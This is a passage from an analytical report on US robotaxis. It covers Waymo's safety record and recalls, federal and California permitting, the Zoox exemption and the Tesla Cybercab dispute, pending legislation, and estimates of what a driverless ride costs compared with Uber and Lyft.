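| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 86% fewer that injured a cyclist. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 against an expected 404. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo doesn't say which vehicle hit the other in these crashes, but software can do less about a driver who comes up too fast from behind.

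Waymo produced these numbers using its own method, although academic journals have reviewed the method and anyone can download the data. Waymo also makes an adjustment that favours it, raising the human injury crash rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. It uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

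Empty miles could also make Waymo's safety record look better than it is, since an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo seems to have a good answer. It says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell about as much as crashes with injuries.

Other limitations matter more for the question of pace. The comparison includes no freeways and hardly any snow, and Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so Waymo has shown that its cars do better than the average driver on these streets, which is easier than doing better than a careful, sober driver in a new car. Waymo also says its cars haven't yet driven enough miles to compare death rates separately. The totals combine several years of software, so they can't show whether the latest version is better or worse than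 the one before.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. In those years operators had to report even small scrapes that most people would never tell the police about, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places (1.28 per million miles against 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

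In Phoenix, the cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers. They had 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where they had driven too little for the result to mean much. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different things, since IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, but the gap is a reason not to judge robotaxi safety by any one percentage.

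Insurance claims are another measure of safety, one that depends partly on who was to blame. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared only with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Nobody can do the same for Tesla, Zoox or the other American operators, because they have to report crashes but not miles. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily reports its mileage.

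### School buses, floods and closed lanes

Self-driving cars can have a good crash record and still make mistakes, because some mistakes almost never end in a crash. Waymo recalled its software several times over such mistakes between late 2025 and the end of 2026. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and for a robotaxi, the company usually updates its own cars or restricts where they drive.

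Waymo's problem with school buses has lasted longest. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children on or off, and some Waymo cars drove past these buses. In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after media reports. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, had finished updating its cars by 17 November, and filed the recall in December.

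The update did not end the problem. The NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, is looking into further school bus incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fleet has grown a lot since then and nearly a year has passed, so the rate of incidents per mile may well have fallen. Even so, a year after Waymo's engineers knew exactly what to fix, their cars were still mishandling a situation that occurs every school day.

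Waymo filed a recall in early May because its cars might slow down for deep water on faster roads but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had already given all its cars an interim fix by then. About two weeks after the filing, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

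Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counted 13 incidents around construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May. In some, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it prioritised avoiding another hazard, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo took the cars off freeways, worked on the software and brought them back. Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred the cars from its freeways two days later, and at the end of November Waymo still had no final fix.

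On the day it filed that recall, Waymo filed another because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to by hand. It had already corrected that fault. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports a related mistake in San Francisco, where a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them.

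A federal investigation doesn't always mean the software was at fault. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, so this is weaker evidence of an unsolved problem than the buses or the closed lanes.

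These failures fit Karpathy's account well. Stop signs and red lights come up thousands of times a day, but a police officer waving traffic through a junction is rare, and the scene is a little different each time. A person who has never met a rolling roadblock can usually work out what the police want, but software trained on few examples may treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

The mistakes are also more alarming in a fleet than in one driver, because all the cars run much the same software. The two November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's entire fleet. One update can fix every car, but until it arrives, they may all make the same mistake.

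### Good enough years earlier?

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that reliability set the pace. Waymo's cars were already much safer than human drivers when there were very few of them. In the four years that IIHS studied, which ended in 2024, the driverless fleet drove about as far as it now drives in three months. Even earlier, after 7.1 million miles, Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). If the software was good enough then, something other than reliability kept the fleet small.

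Excessive safety standards may be one reason deployment is slow. Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, responded to the IIHS results by complaining that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

Part of the reply is that nobody could have known in time how safe the cars were. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million driverless miles, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles. The human rate in the IIHS study was 4.06, so the cars might have been far safer than people or considerably more dangerous. By the end of the IIHS study, the plausible range for the cars had narrowed to between 1.0 and 1.6. The early evidence on deaths was weaker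 still. Even if nobody had died in the first 7.1 million miles, the upper limit from the 3/*n* rule would have been almost 40 times the human death rate.

This reply is convincing up to about 2023 but less so afterwards. A cautious company or regulator had good reason to keep the fleet small while the results could still have been luck. Once the injury figures were clear, the remaining doubt about deaths justified expanding carefully, but hardly justified staying at a few million miles.

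The critic also bases "good enough" on the streets where Waymo chose to drive. Waymo's cars were safe on mapped city streets, mostly in dry places, and the company kept them away from much of what they could not handle. When it let them onto freeways, they drove into closed lanes. Software can be good enough for central Phoenix but not for a flooded road in Houston, and a company that can only serve places like central Phoenix can deploy its cars in fewer places.

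Other companies lacked software as reliable as Waymo's, as Cruise's accident in 2023 showed. Reliability was probably the limiting factor for most developers until they closed, though richer backers might have given them more time.

Waymo's crash figures on ordinary city streets allow a rough test of whether poor safety was holding the fleet back. If it was, growth should have followed a clear improvement in safety. But the reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million, a 38-fold increase in distance. Something other than the crash rate must have changed to allow that growth. It could still have been another kind of reliability. A car that stops less often and needs less help from remote staff may crash just as often, but it is much cheaper to run.

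## The case that government permission sets the pace

Waymo gained much broader legal permission as it grew, though its crash rate barely changed. In November 2022, California let the company carry passengers in San Francisco without a safety driver, but did not let it charge them. By August 2026, Waymo could sell driverless rides in 18 of the state's counties. The cars might have spread sooner if officials had approved them earlier.

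### Who approves what

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate how companies use it. NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, but it doesn't approve new models before they reach the road. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the standards, and NHTSA investigates if it appears to fall short. Most other countries require manufacturers to get approval first, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

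Regulators wrote most of these standards for cars with human drivers. The standards cause little trouble for a company that adds sensors and software to a car with a steering wheel and pedals. Waymo does this, and it had been selling driverless rides for years when NHTSA granted the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi service in July 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). A company that wants to leave out the wheel and pedals must either argue that its car complies anyway or apply for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA generally has to conclude that the exemption serves the public interest and that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that meets the standards, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

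No federal standard covers how well the software drives. *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (Axios, 2026) reported that NHTSA acknowledged this when it exempted Zoox, and said it had no authority to demand safer driving when deciding on an exemption. It could ask whether the car stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but not whether the software brakes at the right moment. NHTSA's main power over driving software comes later, through investigations and recalls. Before that, the states mostly decide whether a car may drive itself.

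### California's permits

California matters most because well over half of Waymo's cars operate there. A company needs a series of permits from two state agencies before it can sell a driverless ride in California (Roth, 2022). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire, decides whether a company may take riders and charge them.

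| Date | Agency | What Waymo could now do in California |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DMV | Test with a safety driver |
| October 2018 | DMV | Test without a safety driver |
| July 2019 | CPUC | Carry passengers in a pilot, with a safety driver |
| September 2021 | DMV | Run a commercial service with safety drivers |
| February 2022 | CPUC | Charge for rides with a safety driver |
| November 2022 | CPUC | Carry passengers without a safety driver, free of charge |
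| August 2023 | CPUC | Charge for driverless rides |
| March 2024 | CPUC | Expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula |
| May 2025 | CPUC | Expand to San José and more of the Peninsula |
| August 2026 | CPUC | Expand across 18 counties and use a new vehicle, the Ojai |

The 2021 permit covered only parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, according to the California DMV. Hawkins noted in *Cruise gets the green light to give driverless rides to passengers* that Waymo's version still required safety drivers. A 2026 Waymo filing implies the opposite order for the two 2022 permits, but Roth reported the driverless permit the day after it was issued, so the filing probably has the order wrong.

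Each time Waymo wanted to sell driverless rides in a new area, it also had to send the CPUC a request, and the waits varied a lot.

| Request | Filed | Approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service | 12 December 2022 | August 2023 | about 8 months |
| Los Angeles and the Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 days |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 days |
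| 18 counties and the Ojai | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 days |

The first wait probably cost Waymo the most, because until it ended Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in California. Yet the CPUC had already approved such a service for a rival, Cruise, which applied in November 2021 and got its approval on 2 June 2022, according to the CPUC. Waymo applied six months later. Either it wasn't ready or it was still collecting earlier permits. The second is quite plausible, because Waymo applied less than a month after it got permission for free driverless rides.

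Opposition doesn't explain why some waits were longer. Los Angeles' transport department, San Mateo County, the city of South San Francisco, San Francisco's transport authority and a taxi workers' group protested the 2024 request, and CPUC (2024) still approved it in six weeks. Nobody protested the 2025 request, but CPUC (2025) took slightly longer to approve it. The 2026 request was much bigger. The commission suspended it for further review until as late as 25 September, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026), but approved it before the deadline. Such suspensions are common, and a company can keep running its existing service during one.

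San Diego is a rough test of whether this last wait held Waymo back. The company had hoped to carry its first riders there in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. It opened about three weeks after the CPUC's decision, but it opened in Denver and Tampa at the same time, and the CPUC has no say in either. In July Waymo was only about to start testing without safety drivers in all three cities, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). The CPUC therefore probably delayed San Diego by weeks at most, unless Waymo had slowed its preparations there because it expected a late decision.

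The wait may have mattered more around Los Angeles and San Francisco, where Waymo already had cars and staff. The approval would more than triple its service area there, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robo-taxis across 18 counties*. But Waymo said it would need time to set up depots and charging sites (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*). The CPUC (2026) decision also covered the Ojai, a vehicle Waymo could not previously use for paid driverless rides in its biggest market, so to that extent the slow permit also delayed a change in the company's costs.

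California can also withdraw permission, as it did for Cruise in 2023 and for Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. Both times the state acted after the cars had made dangerous mistakes, so poor reliability was at least part of the cause.

### Zoox's exemption

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2022 the company certified that the vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December 2024 an inspection report listed several apparent violations, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). In a letter to the agency, Zoox said it had certified the cars in good faith on a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but acknowledged that NHTSA thought some human controls and visibility aids were required.

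Zoox then gave up the argument and asked for permission. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025) reported that Zoox got an exemption for research and demonstration in August 2025. This let the company give rides but not charge for them. It applied for a commercial exemption that September and received it about ten months later, at the end of July 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the commercial exemption runs until July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, mirrors and brakes.

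The exemption's conditions cover more than the number of cars. Carrier Management reports that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, must keep all its remote operators in the United States, must publish maps of where the cars run, and must report crashes and inappropriate stops. Zoox still needs state and local approval to charge fares. NHTSA can tighten or loosen the conditions depending on how the cars behave, and can withdraw the exemption. These powers let the agency supervise Zoox's driving software even though it has no standard for such software.

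NHTSA concedes that the process has been slow. It described its exemption rules as "designed for traditional vehicles" and said that driverless applications needed a lot of follow-up, according to Wccftech's *Tesla Shares Rise By 4% After NHTSA Letter*. Four years passed between Zoox's first certification and the exemption that let it charge for rides. Zoox spent more than half of that time defending a claim that NHTSA doubted from the start, though a company that applied for an exemption in 2022 might also have waited a long time.

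### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla took the route that Zoox had abandoned and self-certified that the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every standard that applied to it. Paid rides began in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026). Every American car gets to market through self-certification, as Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. The dispute is over whether self-certification can work for a car that lacks controls the standards mention.

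Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that a week later NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. One request concerns the brake standard, under which "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA also asked whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla then removed them, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling safety equipment.

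Lambert expects Tesla to argue that standards written for human drivers don't apply to a car that never has one. The argument has some merit, because a camera-based system doesn't need mirrors. But NHTSA didn't accept similar reasoning from Zoox. In June 2026 it also proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in cars that no human will ever drive, which suggests that the existing requirement covers them.

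Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* on 6 November that Tesla had replied, but that the public version of its reply was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA had not given a verdict by then.

Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) suggests that Tesla is betting the rules will change before the dispute has consequences for it. The audit has not taken the Cybercab off the road, and as of October, Tesla planned to expand to Dallas and sell the first cars to customers by the end of the year. An exemption would easily have covered the first 1,000 Cybercabs, but Tesla would have had to wait for it and, under terms like Zoox's, could not have sold any of the cars. The exemption's cap would become an obstacle later, because Elon Musk wants to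 build millions of Cybercabs.

### Nine years of federal bills

Congress has tried several times to replace this arrangement with one national law. In 2017 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states and cities from placing "unreasonable restrictions" on driverless cars. A similar Senate bill, the AV START Act, passed committee unanimously but never reached the Senate floor. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that cities and safety groups objected to losing state and local powers, trial lawyers to clauses that would keep injured people out of court, and cycling groups to a lack of protection for people outside the car. A rewrite in December 2018 did not win over the main opponents, and the bill failed. A 2021 version also failed.

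The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require each developer to write a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe enough, and would stop states from banning vehicles that have one. It would also let developers remove manual controls. One proposal before the House would raise the exemption cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year. In February a panel of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the bill 12 to 11, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped write the bill, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, though she expected both parties to agree on a law eventually.

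Trucks have done better. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion bill that mostly funds roads and public transport, would give the transport department two years to write a safety standard requiring driverless trucks to be at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. A person would still have to ride aboard vehicles carrying hazardous cargo or schoolchildren. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States, hold commercial licences and count their monitoring time as driving time. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes these provisions, though only a committee had passed the bill.

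| Bill | How far it got |
|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (2017) | Passed the House unanimously |
| AV START Act (2017) | Passed a Senate committee |
| SELF DRIVE Act (2021) | Stayed in committee |
| SELF DRIVE Act (2026) | Advanced by a House panel, 12–11 |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (2026) | Passed a House committee, without major driverless provisions |
| BUILD America 250 Act (2026) | Passed a House committee, 62–2 |

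In July, the truck bill's main backer, Sam Graves, postponed the House vote until after the August recess, according to Ogozalek (2026, *Graves*). Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of the 2026 bills since.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The senior Democrats on the two committees that handle car safety, Frank Pallone and Maria Cantwell, would normally become their chairs. Pallone said of the SELF DRIVE Act in February that it would "take time to get this right", and Cantwell has opposed attaching driverless car rules to a highway bill. A law that overrides the states as broadly as the 2026 draft would now looks less likely, but one with stricter reporting of crashes and stoppages may have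 a better chance.

The elections don't change who runs NHTSA, which has been rewriting its standards without Congress. Between March and June 2026 it proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters. It also proposed to relax a rule on where to put the tyre label and to stop requiring a brake pedal for these cars. It plans similar changes for mirrors, lights and other equipment. Once it has finished, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The 2,500 cap would then matter very little, whatever Congress did. Standards for the driving itself will take longer, since the research project behind them runs for three years.

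### What each side wants

The industry says that the lack of a national law is costing the United States its lead. Jeff Farrah, who heads an association whose members include Waymo and Zoox, told senators that American companies had to "fight with one hand tied behind their backs" against China (Farrah, 2026, *Hit the Road, Mac*). He also cited the more than 39,000 people who died on American roads in 2024 and argued that driverless cars would remove human error. But in the same testimony, he described the United States as the current world leader, with deployments rising steadily. The US Chamber of Commerce likewise told NHTSA that exempting Zoox would help maintain American leadership (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*).

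Safety advocates think the government is already moving too fast. Cathy Chase, who heads Advocates for Highway Safety, complained to Axios of "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment when there was no evidence yet that the cars were safe. Her claim about the evidence is hard to defend for Waymo on city streets, given its injury record, but it is fairer for Tesla and Zoox, whose crash rates outsiders can't work out. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected more narrowly that the SELF DRIVE Act would not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely.

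Cities are more concerned about blocked streets. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reported that the city took its complaints to Washington after Waymo cars caused trouble during a power cut and in traffic jams on 4 July. State agencies can approve a service over a city's objections, which gives San Francisco reason to seek help elsewhere. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, reported that a local congressman, Kevin Mullin, has proposed national procedures for robotaxis that encounter emergency crews. Even NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, who wants the cars deployed, wrote to developers in July about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders.

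Unions' main concern is jobs. In 2018 Democrats opposed any mention of trucks in the Senate bill because of worries about truck drivers' jobs. Organised labour also criticised Zoox's application, and a service employees' union has filed a complaint against Waymo with the CPUC, which Waymo (2026) has asked the commission to dismiss. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that driverless trucks are now drawing lawsuits too. Better crash figures are unlikely to satisfy a union that wants to protect drivers' jobs, so this opposition may last longer than the safety advocates' objections.

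### How much the federal rules hold back

If the exemption cap were limiting robotaxi fleets, companies would be close to reaching it. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it received permission for 5,000 over two years, so it would have to grow its fleet almost fiftyfold to use the whole allowance.

The cap could still do harm even if no company reaches it, because a company may decide that so few cars don't justify building a factory, and so stay small or never start. Suppose that designing a car without a steering wheel and tooling up to make it costs $500 million. Spread over 5,000 cars, that adds $100,000 to each, which raises the cost per passenger mile by 67 cents in the illustrative robotaxi budget used earlier. With a cap of 90,000 a year, a company could spread the $500 million over 180,000 cars in two years, at about $2,800 each.

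But a company could also leave the steering wheel in, since no federal cap applies to an ordinary car that drives itself. The exemption rules can therefore deprive the industry of, at most, the advantage of a purpose-built car over a converted one. Waymo's 4,000 cars needed no exemption. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in October that the key to growth was getting the approvals to deploy Cybercabs as fast as Tesla could build them. Yet Tesla already makes the Model Y in large numbers and uses it as a robotaxi with its steering wheel in place, and some of those cars still carried a human monitor, which the Cybercab's certification can't explain.

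The lack of a national law has probably mattered even less. The Eno Center for Transportation notes that no company ran a commercial driverless service in 2018, and that deployment has since grown in several states without a federal framework. If the AV START Act had passed that year, carmakers could have built more cars without steering wheels, but they would still have lacked the software to drive them. A national law could matter more now, especially if it let robotaxis into places that have resisted them, such as New York City.

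Even a small rule can hold up driverless trucks. A truck that stops on the road needs warning devices around it, which the driver normally gets out to place. The developer Aurora asked to use lights mounted on the cab instead. Federal truck regulators refused, Aurora sued, and in January 2026 it got a temporary waiver that other operators could use too. Covington describes the rule as a barrier to driverless trucks. Truck developers had no easy way around it, whereas a robotaxi company can avoid a similar problem by keeping the steering wheel.

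Zoox will provide a clearer test than Tesla, whose legal position is still in doubt. Until July 2026 Zoox could not charge a fare, so it had little reason to build many cars. It now has federal permission for 4,895 more. If its fleet grows quickly once it has state and local approval, the lack of federal permission was probably holding it back. If the fleet stays at a few hundred cars, something else was limiting its growth.

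## Whether a driverless ride costs less than a driven one

In the third quarter of 2026, the average Waymo ride in California was 4.25 miles long, and the cars drove almost four more miles empty for each ride. That average ride probably cost Waymo between $10 and $13, counting the car and its upkeep but not research or entering new cities. This is less than an American Uber or Lyft driver earns from an average trip, though those trips may be longer. The range is based on outsiders' estimates and simple assumptions, because Alphabet does not report Waymo's costs or revenue separately.

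### The Jaguar and the Ojai

Since 2020 Waymo has relied on the Jaguar I-Pace, an ordinary electric car that it fits with sensors and computers. The newer Ojai is a roomier van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds as a robotaxi. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a finished Jaguar costs about $200,000 and an Ojai about $125,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*.

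Part of the saving comes from the sensors. The Ojai has 13 cameras, down from 29 on the Jaguar. Waymo (2026) attributes the saving to sharper cameras, its own chips and falling prices for lidar and radar, but gives no dollar figure. newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the new driving hardware costs under $20,000 per vehicle, less than half the cost of the old.

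The reported costs of the parts add up to much less than Morgan Stanley's total of $125,000. The bare Zeekr vehicle reportedly costs about $38,000. The United States puts a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, but Waymo imports stripped-down bodies valued at $10,000 to $20,000, so the tariff adds at most $20,000. With $20,000 of driving hardware, the sum is at most $78,000, which leaves $47,000 unexplained. Fitting the equipment in Arizona must account for some of the gap. The hardware price may also be a goal for mass production that Waymo has not reached yet. *Booking.com of robotaxi*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, mentions a Waymo target of under $50,000, which is even further from $125,000.

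Few of Waymo's passengers rode in its cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, for most of 2026. Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 19 August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*), when it had only about 300 in service (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*). The number has grown since. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted 102 Ojais and 98 Jaguars at one depot, the first time Ojais outnumbered Jaguars there. But those 200 cars are a small part of a fleet of 4,000, most of which was probably still Jaguars.

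### The cost of a 4.25-mile ride

Waymo's cars drive roughly 50 million miles a quarter, or about 50,000 miles a year each, which matches the starting example in the cost model. The number of rides is less certain. Sacra gives more than 500,000 trips a week in early November, or about 18 a day per car, but Waymo was already reporting more than 500,000 in June, so the real number is probably higher by now.

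Remote assistance looks cheap. Remote staff helped the cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in California in both the second and third quarters, according to Hubbard. If each instance takes five minutes of work by someone who costs $40 an hour, the help costs 1.6 cents per mile driven, or 6.5 cents if the staff spend three-quarters of their shift waiting for a car to need help. Both are below the 10 cents in the model. Better software would reduce how often the cars need help, but on these assumptions remote help costs too little to have kept Waymo's fleet small.

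Insurance and depot costs are harder to estimate. The model uses an assumed $20,000 a year per car, but parking and charging space in San Francisco could easily raise that. Every extra $10,000 a year would add 38 cents per passenger mile.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Jaguar | about $200,000 | Morgan Stanley's estimate |
| Finished Ojai | about $125,000 | Morgan Stanley's estimate |
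| Working life | 5 years | assumption |
| Miles per car per year | about 50,000 | calculated from reported mileage and fleet size |
| Insurance, depot and similar | $20,000 a year | assumption |
| Electricity, tyres and repairs | 30 cents per mile driven | assumption |
| Remote assistance | 10 cents per mile driven | assumption; Waymo reports the stops but not their cost |
| Miles with a passenger | 52.1% | Waymo's California filing |
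| Average ride | 4.25 miles | Waymo's California filing |

With these inputs, the model gives the following costs.

| | Jaguar | Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per mile driven | $1.60 | $1.30 |
| Cost per passenger mile | $3.07 | $2.50 |
| Cost of a 4.25-mile ride | $13.05 | $10.60 |

BCG, a consulting firm, puts the cost of a new service far higher, at $5 to $10 per kilometre (about $8 to $16 per mile). It expects American operators to cut this to 80 cents per kilometre (about $1.30 per mile) by 2035.

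Much of the difference may come from scale. BCG estimates that an operator has to spend $15 million to $30 million, mostly on software, connectivity and mapping, before it can start a commercial service in a new American city. If a new service has 100 cars that each drive 20,000 miles in the first year, that is $7.50 to $15 per mile. Spread over 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year for five years, it is 6 to 12 cents per mile. BCG's range is therefore believable for a service in its first year, and the lower range is believable for a large, established service like Waymo's in San Francisco.

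### Nearly half the miles are empty

The cost of a ride rose in the third quarter because Waymo's cars drove a larger share of their miles empty. In California, the share of miles with a passenger fell from 58.9% in the second quarter to 52.1% in the third. At the same cost per mile driven, that raises the cost per passenger mile by 13% (0.589 ÷ 0.521 = 1.13). For an Ojai, the cost rises from $2.21 to $2.50 per passenger mile, which cancels more than half of what Waymo saves by running an Ojai instead of a Jaguar.

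The 13% increase holds only if the cost per mile driven stays the same. If cars that would otherwise have been parked drove more, their insurance and purchase price did not change, and each extra mile cost only about 40 cents for running the car and remote help. The increase would then be nearer 10 cents per passenger mile. If Waymo added cars that carried few riders, the increase would be closer to the full 13%.

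In the third quarter, Waymo drove about five million more miles in California than in the second, and more than four million of those added miles had no passenger. The number of rides fell 3%. The share of miles with a passenger had risen from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, but it lost about half of that gain that quarter. It fell even though the average ride grew from 3.93 to 4.25 miles, which should have raised it.

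Hubbard offers three possible causes. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, especially in July and August, when ridership was weak. Waymo may have been moving cars to prepare for new territory. Or it may have spread its cars less efficiently while they were only partly back on the freeways.

The freeway explanation seems the weakest of the three, because the second quarter's figure was still 41.1% even though Waymo left the freeways in the second half of May. The explanation that the fleet had outgrown demand fits better with another of Hubbard's numbers, which shows that miles driven with no ride assigned rose 50% in one quarter. But cars preparing for new territory would also have no ride assigned, and California approved a much larger service area in the middle of the quarter.

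If the empty miles come from preparing new areas, the cost is temporary, and their share should fall once those areas open. If the fleet has outgrown demand, the next car in California will earn less than the average one, and buying it makes sense only if Waymo expects many more riders later. Rides jumped in September to the highest monthly total so far, so some of the spare capacity may already be in use.

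### Fares against Uber and Lyft

In the second quarter of 2026, American riders paid a median of $18.01 for an Uber and $14.99 for a Lyft, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy*. The companies kept average fees of $5.30 and $3.11 per trip, and drivers' gross pay averaged $15.78. Drivers pay for their car and fuel from that. A robotaxi replaces both the driver and the driver's car, so its cost should be compared with the full $15.78. The Jaguar, at $13.05, and the Ojai, at $10.60, both cost less.

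But Gridwise's trips may well be longer than Waymo's. If the average driven trip is more than 5.1 miles, the driver is cheaper per mile than the Jaguar, and above 6.3 miles, cheaper than the Ojai too. A robotaxi company also has to pay for an app, customer support and card fees, which Uber and Lyft cover from their share of the fare. So removing the driver probably saves money on short city trips today, but a few wrong assumptions could erase the small saving.

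Passengers have seen little of any saving. In January 2026, Obi (2026), an app that compares ride prices, reported that Tesla charged an average of $1.99 per kilometre in the San Francisco Bay Area, less than half as much as Waymo, Uber or Lyft. A Tesla ride in San Francisco averaged $8.17 but came with a longer wait, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Tesla was still paying a safety driver to sit in each car, so its fares reflect how much it was willing to lose, not what driverless rides cost. In August, Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) warned that a Zoox ride could cost more than an Uber.

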